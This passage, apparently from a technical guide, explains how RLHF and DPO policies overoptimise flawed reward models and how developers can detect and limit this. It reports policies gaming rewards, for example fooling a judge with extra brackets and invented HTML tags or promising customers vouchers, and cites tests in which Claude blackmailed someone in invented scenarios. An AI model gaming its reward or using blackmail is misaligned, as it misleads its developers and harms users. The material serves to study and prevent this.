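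This kind of noise can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

The calculation above assumes that extreme errors are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where they are not. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases.

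For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000 because of some error. A policy can learn to produce such answers 1% of the time and leave the other 99% as they were. Its average score then rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If it instead learns to produce answers that score above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, its average score rises by the same amount at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. The KL penalty is almost zero in both cases, and the answers are no better than before.

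When a reward model's errors are normally distributed, occasionally producing answers with extreme scores does little to raise the average score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, producing answers that score above 5 in 1% of cases requires a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats and raises the average by only 0.05. Shifting all the answers slightly towards higher scores would raise it by 0.44 with the same divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes quality rise indefinitely if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

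They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary sampled text looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring strings of tokens found no sign of heavy tails either. If a policy used the best string for the larger model 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, and this would take 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but it suggests that heavy tails are not the usual reason reward models fail.

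Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell because the reward model's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have light-tailed random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but answers that score above 4 have an average quality of only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers with large positive errors. A reward model can therefore become less useful as the developer demands higher scores, even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero.

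Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed problem by limiting how high the reward can go, which is sensible when the reward includes something with no natural ceiling, such as sales revenue. But a limit can cause a new problem if the extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Limiting the reward also doesn't fix errors that depend on quality.

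### Choosing among samples without training

Best-of-n needs no training, but it can still overoptimise. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. They prove that, under their assumptions, the true reward either rises throughout as n grows, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Overoptimisation is therefore not inevitable, but once the true reward starts to fall after rising, drawing more samples won't make it recover.

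Besides limiting n, a developer can choose among the answers less aggressively. Soft best-of-n picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where *r* is its score and λ is a setting. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 and λ is 1, the probabilities are 55%, 20%, 12% and 12%. When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method is in effect ordinary best-of-n. The drawback is that the developer has to tune both n and λ.

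Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples for each prompt. The average number of samples is the only parameter to tune. If scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score, so it can imitate the policy that KL-penalised training would aim for with little compute. Both methods still need some measure of true quality to find the right setting.

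*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the starting policy limits what any selection method can achieve. Suppose the best answers make up 1% of what the policy writes, and the reward model's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any selection method will fall short of those answers by at least 0.25 on average, however many samples it draws. If the best answers made up 4% of the output, that minimum would be 0.125. Improving the policy can therefore help as much as improving the reward model. The paper cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), among other work, as evidence that language models often produce good answers when sampled many times.

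Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a public reward model to pick the answers. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws many samples but limits how much it favours the highest scores. An answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. Accuracy with this method did not fall as the number of samples grew, and they prove that this holds in general, though the developer still has to choose how strongly to limit the preference for high scores.

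Too much pessimism wastes useful information, at least in training. Wang and colleagues compared several methods, using a separate reward model as the gold scorer. Plain PPO reached a peak gain of 1.20, but a policy trained to do well under the worst plausible reward reached only 0.79, and two methods based on ensembles of reward models reached 0.94 and 1.00. Their own method, which minimises the worst plausible regret, reached 1.43. Regret here is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same possible reward function. Each figure averages five runs, but the policy and reward models were small. These results are a good reason to compare any pessimistic method with plain training stopped at the right time.

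### Finding the limit and acting on it

A best-of-n experiment is the cheapest way for the shop to find out where its own reward model starts to fail. The shop samples 256 replies to each of 200 prompts and records which reply the reward model scores highest among the first 4, 16, 64 and 256. Raters then compare each of these top-scoring replies with one chosen at random from the same 256. Here are some invented results, with scores in standard deviations above the average.

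| n | Average score of the pick | Raters prefer the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 66% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 67% |
| 256 | 2.8 | 60% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop at 256 could be chance. To check, the shop can ask raters to compare the picks from 16 and 256 directly. If they prefer the pick from 16 on 117 of 200 prompts where the two differ, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%, which is reasonable evidence of overoptimisation. The shop should cap n at 16, because 64 requires four times as many samples for no clear benefit. It should also check each kind of prompt separately, since quality may peak at a much lower n for complaints about refunds than for general questions.

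If raters prefer the reward model's picks only about half the time even at n = 4, no cap will help, and the shop should not use this reward model for selection or training. If quality peaks early but a reliable check exists, choosing with the check is usually better. Suppose a policy writes a correct program 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. A program that passes is then correct 84% of the time, whether the developer drew 10 samples or 1,000 to find it. Selection with a reward model always takes the highest-scoring sample, so drawing more samples makes it more likely to pick an extreme error.

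As in training, a verifier's false positives matter more on problems the policy rarely solves, so harder problems need stricter tests. The verifier also can't rely on matching a reference answer, because nobody has one for a customer's new question. Unit tests and proof checkers can work without one.

A reward model that passes a best-of-n test may still fail in reinforcement learning, because 256 samples reach only 4.5 nats of KL divergence and a training run can go much further. The developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals of KL divergence and have raters compare each one with the starting policy on the same 200 prompts. The run should stop once quality levels off, even if the proxy score is still rising. DPO needs the same check, because Aouad and colleagues note that methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall in quality. If quality levels off before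 the policy is good enough, training longer against the same reward model won't help, and the developer needs to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers.

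## Keeping a reward model accurate while the policy changes

The reward model needs new comparisons because the old ones use answers from an earlier version of the policy. As training changes what the policy writes, fewer and fewer of its answers resemble the ones raters compared. The reward model still scores every answer, and the score looks the same whether the model was trained on thousands of similar examples or none.

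Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's original replies promised the customer a voucher. Then 10,000 comparisons of two replies each would contain about 20 such replies. If the reward model scores these replies 1.73 too high, the best policy with β at 0.25 promises a voucher in half its replies. The scores of half the new policy's replies then depend on what the network learned from about 20 examples. Wang and colleagues describe this as an error that depends on the decision, because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

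### Long runs, new tools and stronger policies

The problem is worse for agents, which take many steps in each run, such as clicks, searches and edits. If 1% of an agent's steps are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, about 10% of ten-step runs contain such a step, but 63% of 100-step runs do.

Long runs also make judging harder. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 123 computer-use runs whose outcome was clear from one screenshot. The judge was always given that screenshot. When others from the same run were added, its precision fell from 56% to 45% and its recall rose slightly, which means it accepted more failed runs. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect. A policy that learns to take more steps could therefore get higher scores without doing better work.

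A new tool can immediately make a reward model out of date, even if the policy's weights stay the same. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, the assistant's runs will include actions that no rater has judged, although its KL divergence from the starting policy is zero. Rules go out of date too. Wan and colleagues point out that a rule may stop working when an application updates, and that a stored answer to "who is the CEO?" becomes wrong when the company appoints someone else.

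Stronger policies make different mistakes, which a verifier may be worse at catching. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judged answers without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected (its true-negative rate) fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger. If the verifier accepted 90% of right answers throughout, J (the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate, minus 1) would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, leaving almost no training signal.

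A developer who looks only at accepted answers could miss the verifier's decline. Suppose the policy improves from 40% right to 70% right over the same period. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then falls from 35% to 28%, even though the verifier has become nearly useless. To detect the decline, the developer has to estimate what fraction of the policy's wrong answers pass. The study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so it shows only that training may cause this decline.

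The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Many developers drop prompts that the policy has already solved, which shifts training towards the problems where such a verifier is least reliable.

Process reward models, which score each step of an answer, can also lose accuracy as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that this happened to one trained before reinforcement learning began. In another study they cite, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. A quick check is to have a language model reword a few hundred current answers without changing their content, then score them again with the reward model. A large drop means that the policy has learned wording that raises the reward.

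People do not have to label every step to retrain a model that scores steps. Wan and colleagues trained their judge on about 10,000 runs labelled by larger models, starting from about 20 that a person had labelled. Checking such a model against human judgment takes more human work. For their benchmark, people labelled 5,634 steps from 278 runs, and only about 500 of the steps were errors. At that rate, a fresh sample of 200 steps would contain about 18 errors, too few to measure how well the model finds them.

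### The maintenance loop

The developer can check the reward model at each saved checkpoint with the following loop:

1. Sample two answers from the current policy to each of 200 prompts kept out of training, and one from the starting policy.
2. Ask raters to compare a current answer with the starting policy's answer, and the two current answers with each other. Randomise the order and hide which policy wrote each answer.
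3. Have a second rater repeat the comparisons between the two current answers.
4. Score all the answers with the reward model, and compare its choices and predicted win rates with the raters' choices.
5. Decide whether to continue, retrain the reward model, stop, or switch to another signal.

For the shop, the results might look like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | Predicted win rate over the start | Raters' win rate over the start | Reward model agrees with rater | Second rater agrees with rater |
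|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 2 | 68% | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| 5 | 81% | 69% | 62% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

The second column averages the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by the score gaps. By 9 nats, this average is 24 points too high. Some overstatement is normal, because selection favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so the last two columns matter more. The reward model's agreement with raters on current answers has fallen by 15 points, give or take about 9, while raters still agree with each other as often as before. People can therefore see differences that the reward model no longer ranks correctly. The shop should stop the run, retrain the reward model, and resume from the checkpoint at 5 nats.

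If the second rater's agreement had also fallen to 55%, the policy's answers would probably have become too similar for anyone to rank, or raters would no longer be able to judge them. Retraining would not help in either case. The shop could find out which by repeating the planted-error pilot on current answers. It should also mix a few dozen old pairs into each batch, since raters' standards can drift too.

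Switching signals makes sense when the same fault returns after retraining. If the assistant keeps promising money in new ways, the shop should add a program or a rubric criterion that checks promises instead of paying raters to find each new wording.

### What the checks cost

For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about

$$\frac{98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons the margin is about 7 points, and with 2,400 it is about 2. Ten checkpoints at the finer level need 24,000 judgments. At the earlier rate of up to $6 per comparison, that costs $144,000, and with experts at $25 each it costs $600,000. These figures cover only the comparisons with the starting policy.

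The shop's results show why the finer level matters. The win rate judged by raters fell from 69% to 66% between the last two checkpoints, too small a drop to distinguish from chance with 200 comparisons. Even a fall from 66% to 60% could be chance, because the difference between two such estimates has a margin of error of about 9 points. Detecting a six-point fall four times out of five would take about 1,000 comparisons at each checkpoint.

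A cheaper plan uses 200 comparisons at each of the ten checkpoints and another 2,400 at each of the two that look best. This takes 6,800 judgments and costs up to $40,800. It will catch a collapse and give a good estimate for the released model, but it can miss a slow decline in between. A team that can afford neither plan cannot know whether its reward model still works, even if the score keeps rising.

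### Scoring the same runs by rule

If some tasks have a reliable check, the developer can monitor the reward model on those tasks without raters. Wan and colleagues did this for policies that operate a computer, using tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that checks the result of each run with a rule. They trained the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with four different rewards, and recorded whether every run during training passed according to the reward and according to the rule. The unconfirmed rise is the increase in the pass rate according to the reward minus the increase according to the rule, over 75 training steps.

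| Reward | Rise under the reward | Rise under the rule | Unconfirmed rise | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |

The first three columns are averages over three kinds of task, in percentage points. By the CUAJudge scores alone, its policy appeared to improve about twice as fast as any other, but five-sixths of that improvement did not appear in the rule's scores.

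A small unconfirmed rise is not enough to make a reward good. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, yet the policy trained with it did no better on test tasks than the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was strict from the start, with a pass rate 16.9 points below the rule's, and the policy learned little from it. The developer therefore needs to track the rise under the rule as well as the gap between the judge and the rule.

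SeekJudge is the closest to the reward models discussed so far. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a network with 9 billion parameters on larger models' judgments. The network summarises each step as text, then generates questions about individual screenshots before scoring the run. Across two policies and three kinds of task, test success was 3.3 points higher after training with this network than after training with the rule (standard error 1.15). This is the best evidence here that a learned reward can replace a rule in agent training, at least for a short training run.

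However, SeekJudge agrees with the rule partly because of how the researchers turned its ratings into a reward. They fitted a small model to the rule's verdicts on about 1,000 runs of the untrained policies. When they repeated the training in one setting without that fit, test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% with it and 30.4% with the rule.

The rule also makes mistakes, so an unconfirmed rise is not always reward hacking. On a separate set of about 1,000 runs, a judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent disagreed with the rule 71 times. A person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge in 48 of those cases. But these runs came from a fixed benchmark, not from a policy trained to satisfy the judge. The rule could easily be right more often in the disagreements that training produces, so a developer who sees the gap grow should have someone read a sample of those disagreements.

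### Retraining between rounds

The most direct way to keep the reward model accurate is to alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work from 2017 and notes that it can be costly.

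The 200 comparisons from a monitoring check are probably too few to retrain on. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. An existing reward model may need fewer to correct one fault, but 2,000 is a sensible budget for a round of retraining and costs up to $12,000. The developer should keep the old comparisons in the training data, because Razin and colleagues' model trained on an equal mix of old and new data was much more accurate on the older data than the one trained only on the policy's answers. The developer also has to hold some of the new comparisons out of retraining and use them to test whether it worked.

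Resuming training from the last checkpoint that raters liked is safer than resuming from the latest one, which may have learned unwanted behaviours from the faulty reward. The new comparisons can correct only the behaviours that appear in them.

Some developers reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy at the start of each round, so that the penalty does not hold back further learning. But Ackermann and colleagues show that, if the reward stays the same, the best policy after *i* rounds with resets is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/*i*. The phrase "I completely understand" added 0.5 to the score and appeared in 2% of the starting policy's replies. With β at 0.25, it would appear in 13% of replies after one round, 53% after two and 89% after three. The shop should therefore reset the reference only after fresh comparisons show that retraining has removed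 the fault.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model current without paying raters. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. The hidden states change as the policy changes, even for the same text.

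After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group, treats them as preferred and rejected, and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within the group, because they tend to bunch together as the policy's answers become more alike. To save computation, R2M updates only the final scoring layer of the reward model and the part that reads the hidden states.

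The researchers compared R2M with simpler ways of changing the reward model. They trained the policies with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group. The figures are win rates judged by language models.

| Reward model | General requests (Llama 3, 8B) | Summaries (Pythia, 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing comparisons | 32.2% | 67.3% |
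| Scoring layer updated from its own rankings | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Training the reward model further on old comparisons helped a little on one task and did harm on the other, as did letting it learn from its own rankings without the hidden states. R2M improved results on both tasks, which suggests that the hidden states helped. Its accuracy on a fixed test set also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. But that test used existing answers, so it does not show how accurately R2M ranked the policy's new ones. The researchers also did not compare R2M with retraining on fresh human labels.

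R2M's main weakness is that its labels come from its own scores. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, and training collapsed. They present this as an example of the problem and do not report running R2M on it. If an apologetic answer scored highest in its group, R2M would label it as preferred and learn to score it even higher.

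The hidden states might help to separate answers that exploit the reward from normal ones. When the researchers sorted answers into these two groups by hand, the average similarity of hidden states was 0.67 and 0.75 within the groups, but 0.45 between them. A classifier could use that difference, but someone would have to label which group exploits the reward, and R2M receives no such label. R2M may make a sound reward model more useful, but it does not replace the maintenance loop.

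### Ensembles and their shared errors

An earlier remedy was to train several reward models and trust answers less when the models disagree. Huang and colleagues cite two 2023 papers that did this, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. Suppose three reward models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Both answers average 2.0, but if the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the first scores 1.9 and the second 0.5, so training pushes the policy less towards the second.

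This works for errors that differ between the models. If all three learned that apologies are good from the same comparisons, they will all score an apologetic answer too high, and the penalty for disagreement will not increase. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Using models from different developers may not solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors. Averaging any number of judges with that correlation could remove at most 56% of the error variance. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the two ensemble methods also produced smaller peak gains than plain PPO. Ensembles are more useful for choosing which answers to send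 to raters than for showing that a reward is still accurate.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and steer the policy towards answers that it is more likely to score correctly. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer, such as adding brackets, greatly raises its score. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a sharp peak in the score must be an error. Gradient regularisation discourages the policy from settling on such peaks by maximising

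$$J - \gamma \,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where *J* is here the average reward, ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction, computes it again, and uses the difference. In one set-up this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

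The researchers first tested the link between gradients and accuracy by training a policy to summarise Reddit posts, with a second reward model as the gold scorer. After each reset of the KL reference, the gradient grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Resets raised the win rate of a policy with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%, but did not improve a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion.

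They then applied the penalty directly. On general instructions, policies trained with gradient regularisation had higher win rates against reference answers than those trained with a KL penalty at all three sizes tested (18.5% to 16.9%, 29.2% to 27.6% and 59.2% to 52.8%). The same language model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the win rates don't measure errors in that model's own preferences.

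The results on school maths are more convincing because the test checks answers against known correct ones. The training reward came from a small language-model judge, which the policy could fool with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 67.8% |
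| Rule, no regularisation | 72.9% |
| Rule, gradient regularisation | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, but a simple rule still did better without it.

The size of the gradient also provides a warning without extra work, since it increased as the policy began to exploit the judge's errors. But a small gradient does not prove that the reward is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a broad region of answers that are all scored too high. A reward model that gave top marks to every confident answer, right or wrong, would have such a region. Their proof also assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text does not. Gradient regularisation is worth trying as a replacement for a KL penalty, with the same checks by raters.

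### When no remedy is practical

All of these remedies need independent evidence of quality, either to correct the reward model or to check whether the remedy worked. Sometimes the developer cannot get this evidence, because people may be unable to judge the policy's current outputs, even with help. This can happen before an agent's runs become very long. On Wan and colleagues' benchmark, which they filled with hard cases, an independent expert agreed with the carefully reviewed verdicts on only 80.9% of runs.

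Judgments can also arrive too late. If raters need two weeks to review a batch of runs and the team changes the tools every week, each batch of judgments applies to a system that is no longer in use. The developer can slow down the changes or limit the reward model to the parts of the task that stay the same. If neither is possible, retraining the reward model will always lag behind the changes.

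Keeping a reward model accurate can also be too expensive. A product with 20 kinds of task needs a separate check for each, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. At 200 comparisons per kind, checking ten checkpoints takes 40,000 judgments and costs up to $240,000. Each estimate is still uncertain by 7 percentage points. Checking only the riskiest kinds is reasonable if the developer also stops using the reward model for training on the others.

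A team in any of these positions can still use a reward model briefly, by collecting one good set of comparisons, training for a short distance, and releasing the last checkpoint that raters have confirmed. It cannot justify a long run, or continuous training on a live product, against a reward model that nobody can check.

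## Training on demonstrations or comparisons without a reward model

When no check or rubric fits and a reward model has failed its tests, a developer can still change how the policy behaves. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. The developer can also train the policy on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, or on comparisons using DPO. None of these methods requires keeping a separate scorer accurate, but bad comparisons do as much harm in DPO as in a reward model.

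### Starting with the prompt

A developer can write an instruction and test it the same day. For example, the shop could tell its assistant to acknowledge an angry customer's problem in one sentence, explain what happens next and promise no money. Raters could then compare replies with and without the instruction on 200 prompts. OpenAI used this kind of remedy when it instructed Codex to suppress creature words.

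An instruction doesn't change the model, so its effect can be fragile. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) prompted three small open models to adopt characters such as a sarcastic or a loving one, then added a line telling them to drop the role-play and answer naturally. The prompted models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Earlier training can also weaken an instruction's effect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by RLVR respond less to a persona in the prompt than models trained on demonstrations.

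### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning makes each word of a demonstrated answer more likely, given the prompt and the words before it. It suits behaviour that people can show more easily than rank, such as writing in a house style or handing a customer over to staff. The policy has no score to exploit, but it will copy any faults in the examples.

Demonstrations of good behaviour can work better when the assistant also discusses its values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone. Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts in which the assistant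 also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The team also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF, and the results were worse than 15%. They believe this reward model was poor at evaluating behaviour in such scenarios. A developer whose reward model has failed testing should therefore not use it to select demonstrations either.

In the most efficient examples, which were quite different from the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test more closely, and the resulting model did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour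 was 19%. These are a company's tests of its own model, and they concern ethics rather than tone, but they are good evidence that a dataset can be improved without adding more examples.

Even excellent demonstrations do not show which similar answers would be bad. If they all open with an apology, training on them cannot establish whether the apology is essential or just the writer's habit. Comparisons can provide that information, which may be one reason InstructGPT's raters preferred the final model to the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

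### Training a character from written principles

A developer who can describe a manner but has few examples of it can have a model write more, as in one form of character training. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. A larger model with those statements in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without seeing the statements, so no human rater compared answers. After DPO on these pairs, the model wrote 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those.

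To test how well the characters persisted, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model write the second. They then used a classifier to predict the character from the second reply. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained only with DPO and from 0.86 to 0.95 for those trained with both stages.

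The comparison with prompting is less clear. A language model judged the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted models' 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which could be chance. The same model had written the preferred answers, so it may have favoured the trained models. Maiya and colleagues report little loss of general ability except with a deliberately malicious character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, fell by about 7 points with both well-meaning characters they tested.

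In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared training on written principles with training on examples. They wanted moderately risk-averse agents, which would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 but turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. They put a description of this character in the prompt of a frozen copy of each model, then trained the model to match the copy's answers without seeing the description. They trained other versions of the models on 1,000 worked answers or, by DPO, on 600 preference pairs, all in the main test's multiple-choice format.

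When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen policies trained from a description made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on worked answers or pairs. When given no menu of options, policies trained on worked answers or pairs often repeated their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble. The Qwen figures for descriptions are for the best of 12, so a developer who tries only one should expect a lower rate. On Gemma models, worked answers and pairs did at least as well as descriptions. The larger Gemma policy trained from a description was too cautious on every question that tested how much risk to accept.

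Fine-tuning can have unintended effects. All four of Dhoot and colleagues' models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a persona trained in one subject often appears in others, at rates that follow a regular pattern, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites several cases in which narrow fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour broadly. If the shop trains a soothing tone on complaints, it should check that the assistant doesn't also use it with customers who only want a delivery date.

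Earlier training also affects what a model learns from demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on how the documents described that behaviour.

### How DPO works

To fit the policy directly to comparisons, DPO starts from the earlier rule that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, solving that rule for the reward gives

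$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The first term is called the implicit reward. The second, *c*(*x*), depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. If raters preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

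where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + $e^{-z}$).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has given the preferred answer a log ratio of +2 and the rejected answer a log ratio of −3. Compared with the start of training, the preferred answer is 7.4 times as likely and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the predicted probability that a rater picks the preferred answer is about 0.62. The loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.47, and the pair still pushes the two log ratios apart about three-quarters as hard as it did at the start.

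With β at 0.01, the same log ratios would give a predicted probability of only 0.51, so the policy would have to move much further to fit the same choice. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the log ratios move apart, however large the gap. A variant called IPO uses the squared difference between the margin and 1 as its loss. With β at 0.1, this loss is lowest when the log ratios are 10 apart.

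The loss also does not depend on whether the preferred answer has become more likely. Log ratios of −5 for the preferred answer and −10 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5, although the preferred answer is now 148 times less likely than at the start. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may not be in the data.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise too, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a similar method called SLiC, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

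Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. When the constraint was weak, most of the largest policies performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, and larger policies were less prone than smaller ones. Penalising length did not prevent it. The win rates reflect GPT-4's judgments rather than people's, but the researchers saw similar trends with another model and another dataset.

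No one would have seen the decline in the training logs, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was closely related to the win rate. DPO therefore requires comparing saved checkpoints, just as training with a reward model does.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to gaps in the data. Suppose a policy can give answers A, B or C and starts out giving A and B equally often. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives A and B equally often, even if it gives each of them 1% of the time and C, which no rater has seen, the other 98%. A reward model can be just as wrong about C, but the developer can inspect its score for C before training a policy on it, whereas DPO puts the error directly into the policy.

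*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem and tested remedies. They trained a policy with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of summaries and used a gold reward model as the judge. With β at 0.01, most methods, including two variants meant to prevent overoptimisation, peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Of the earlier remedies, only χPO, which uses a stronger penalty, avoided the decline.

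Their own remedy gives less weight to pairs of answers that the policy has become unlikely to write. It multiplies each pair's loss by both answers' probability ratios, up to a limit. The pair with log ratios of +2 and −3 would get a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, while the pair with −5 and −10 would get almost none and so would barely affect training. In the summary experiments, the policy trained this way kept improving or levelled off. On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's 74% of the time, compared with 71% for plain DPO. The researchers compare the effect to early stopping, which a developer can do more simply by choosing a checkpoint that raters like.

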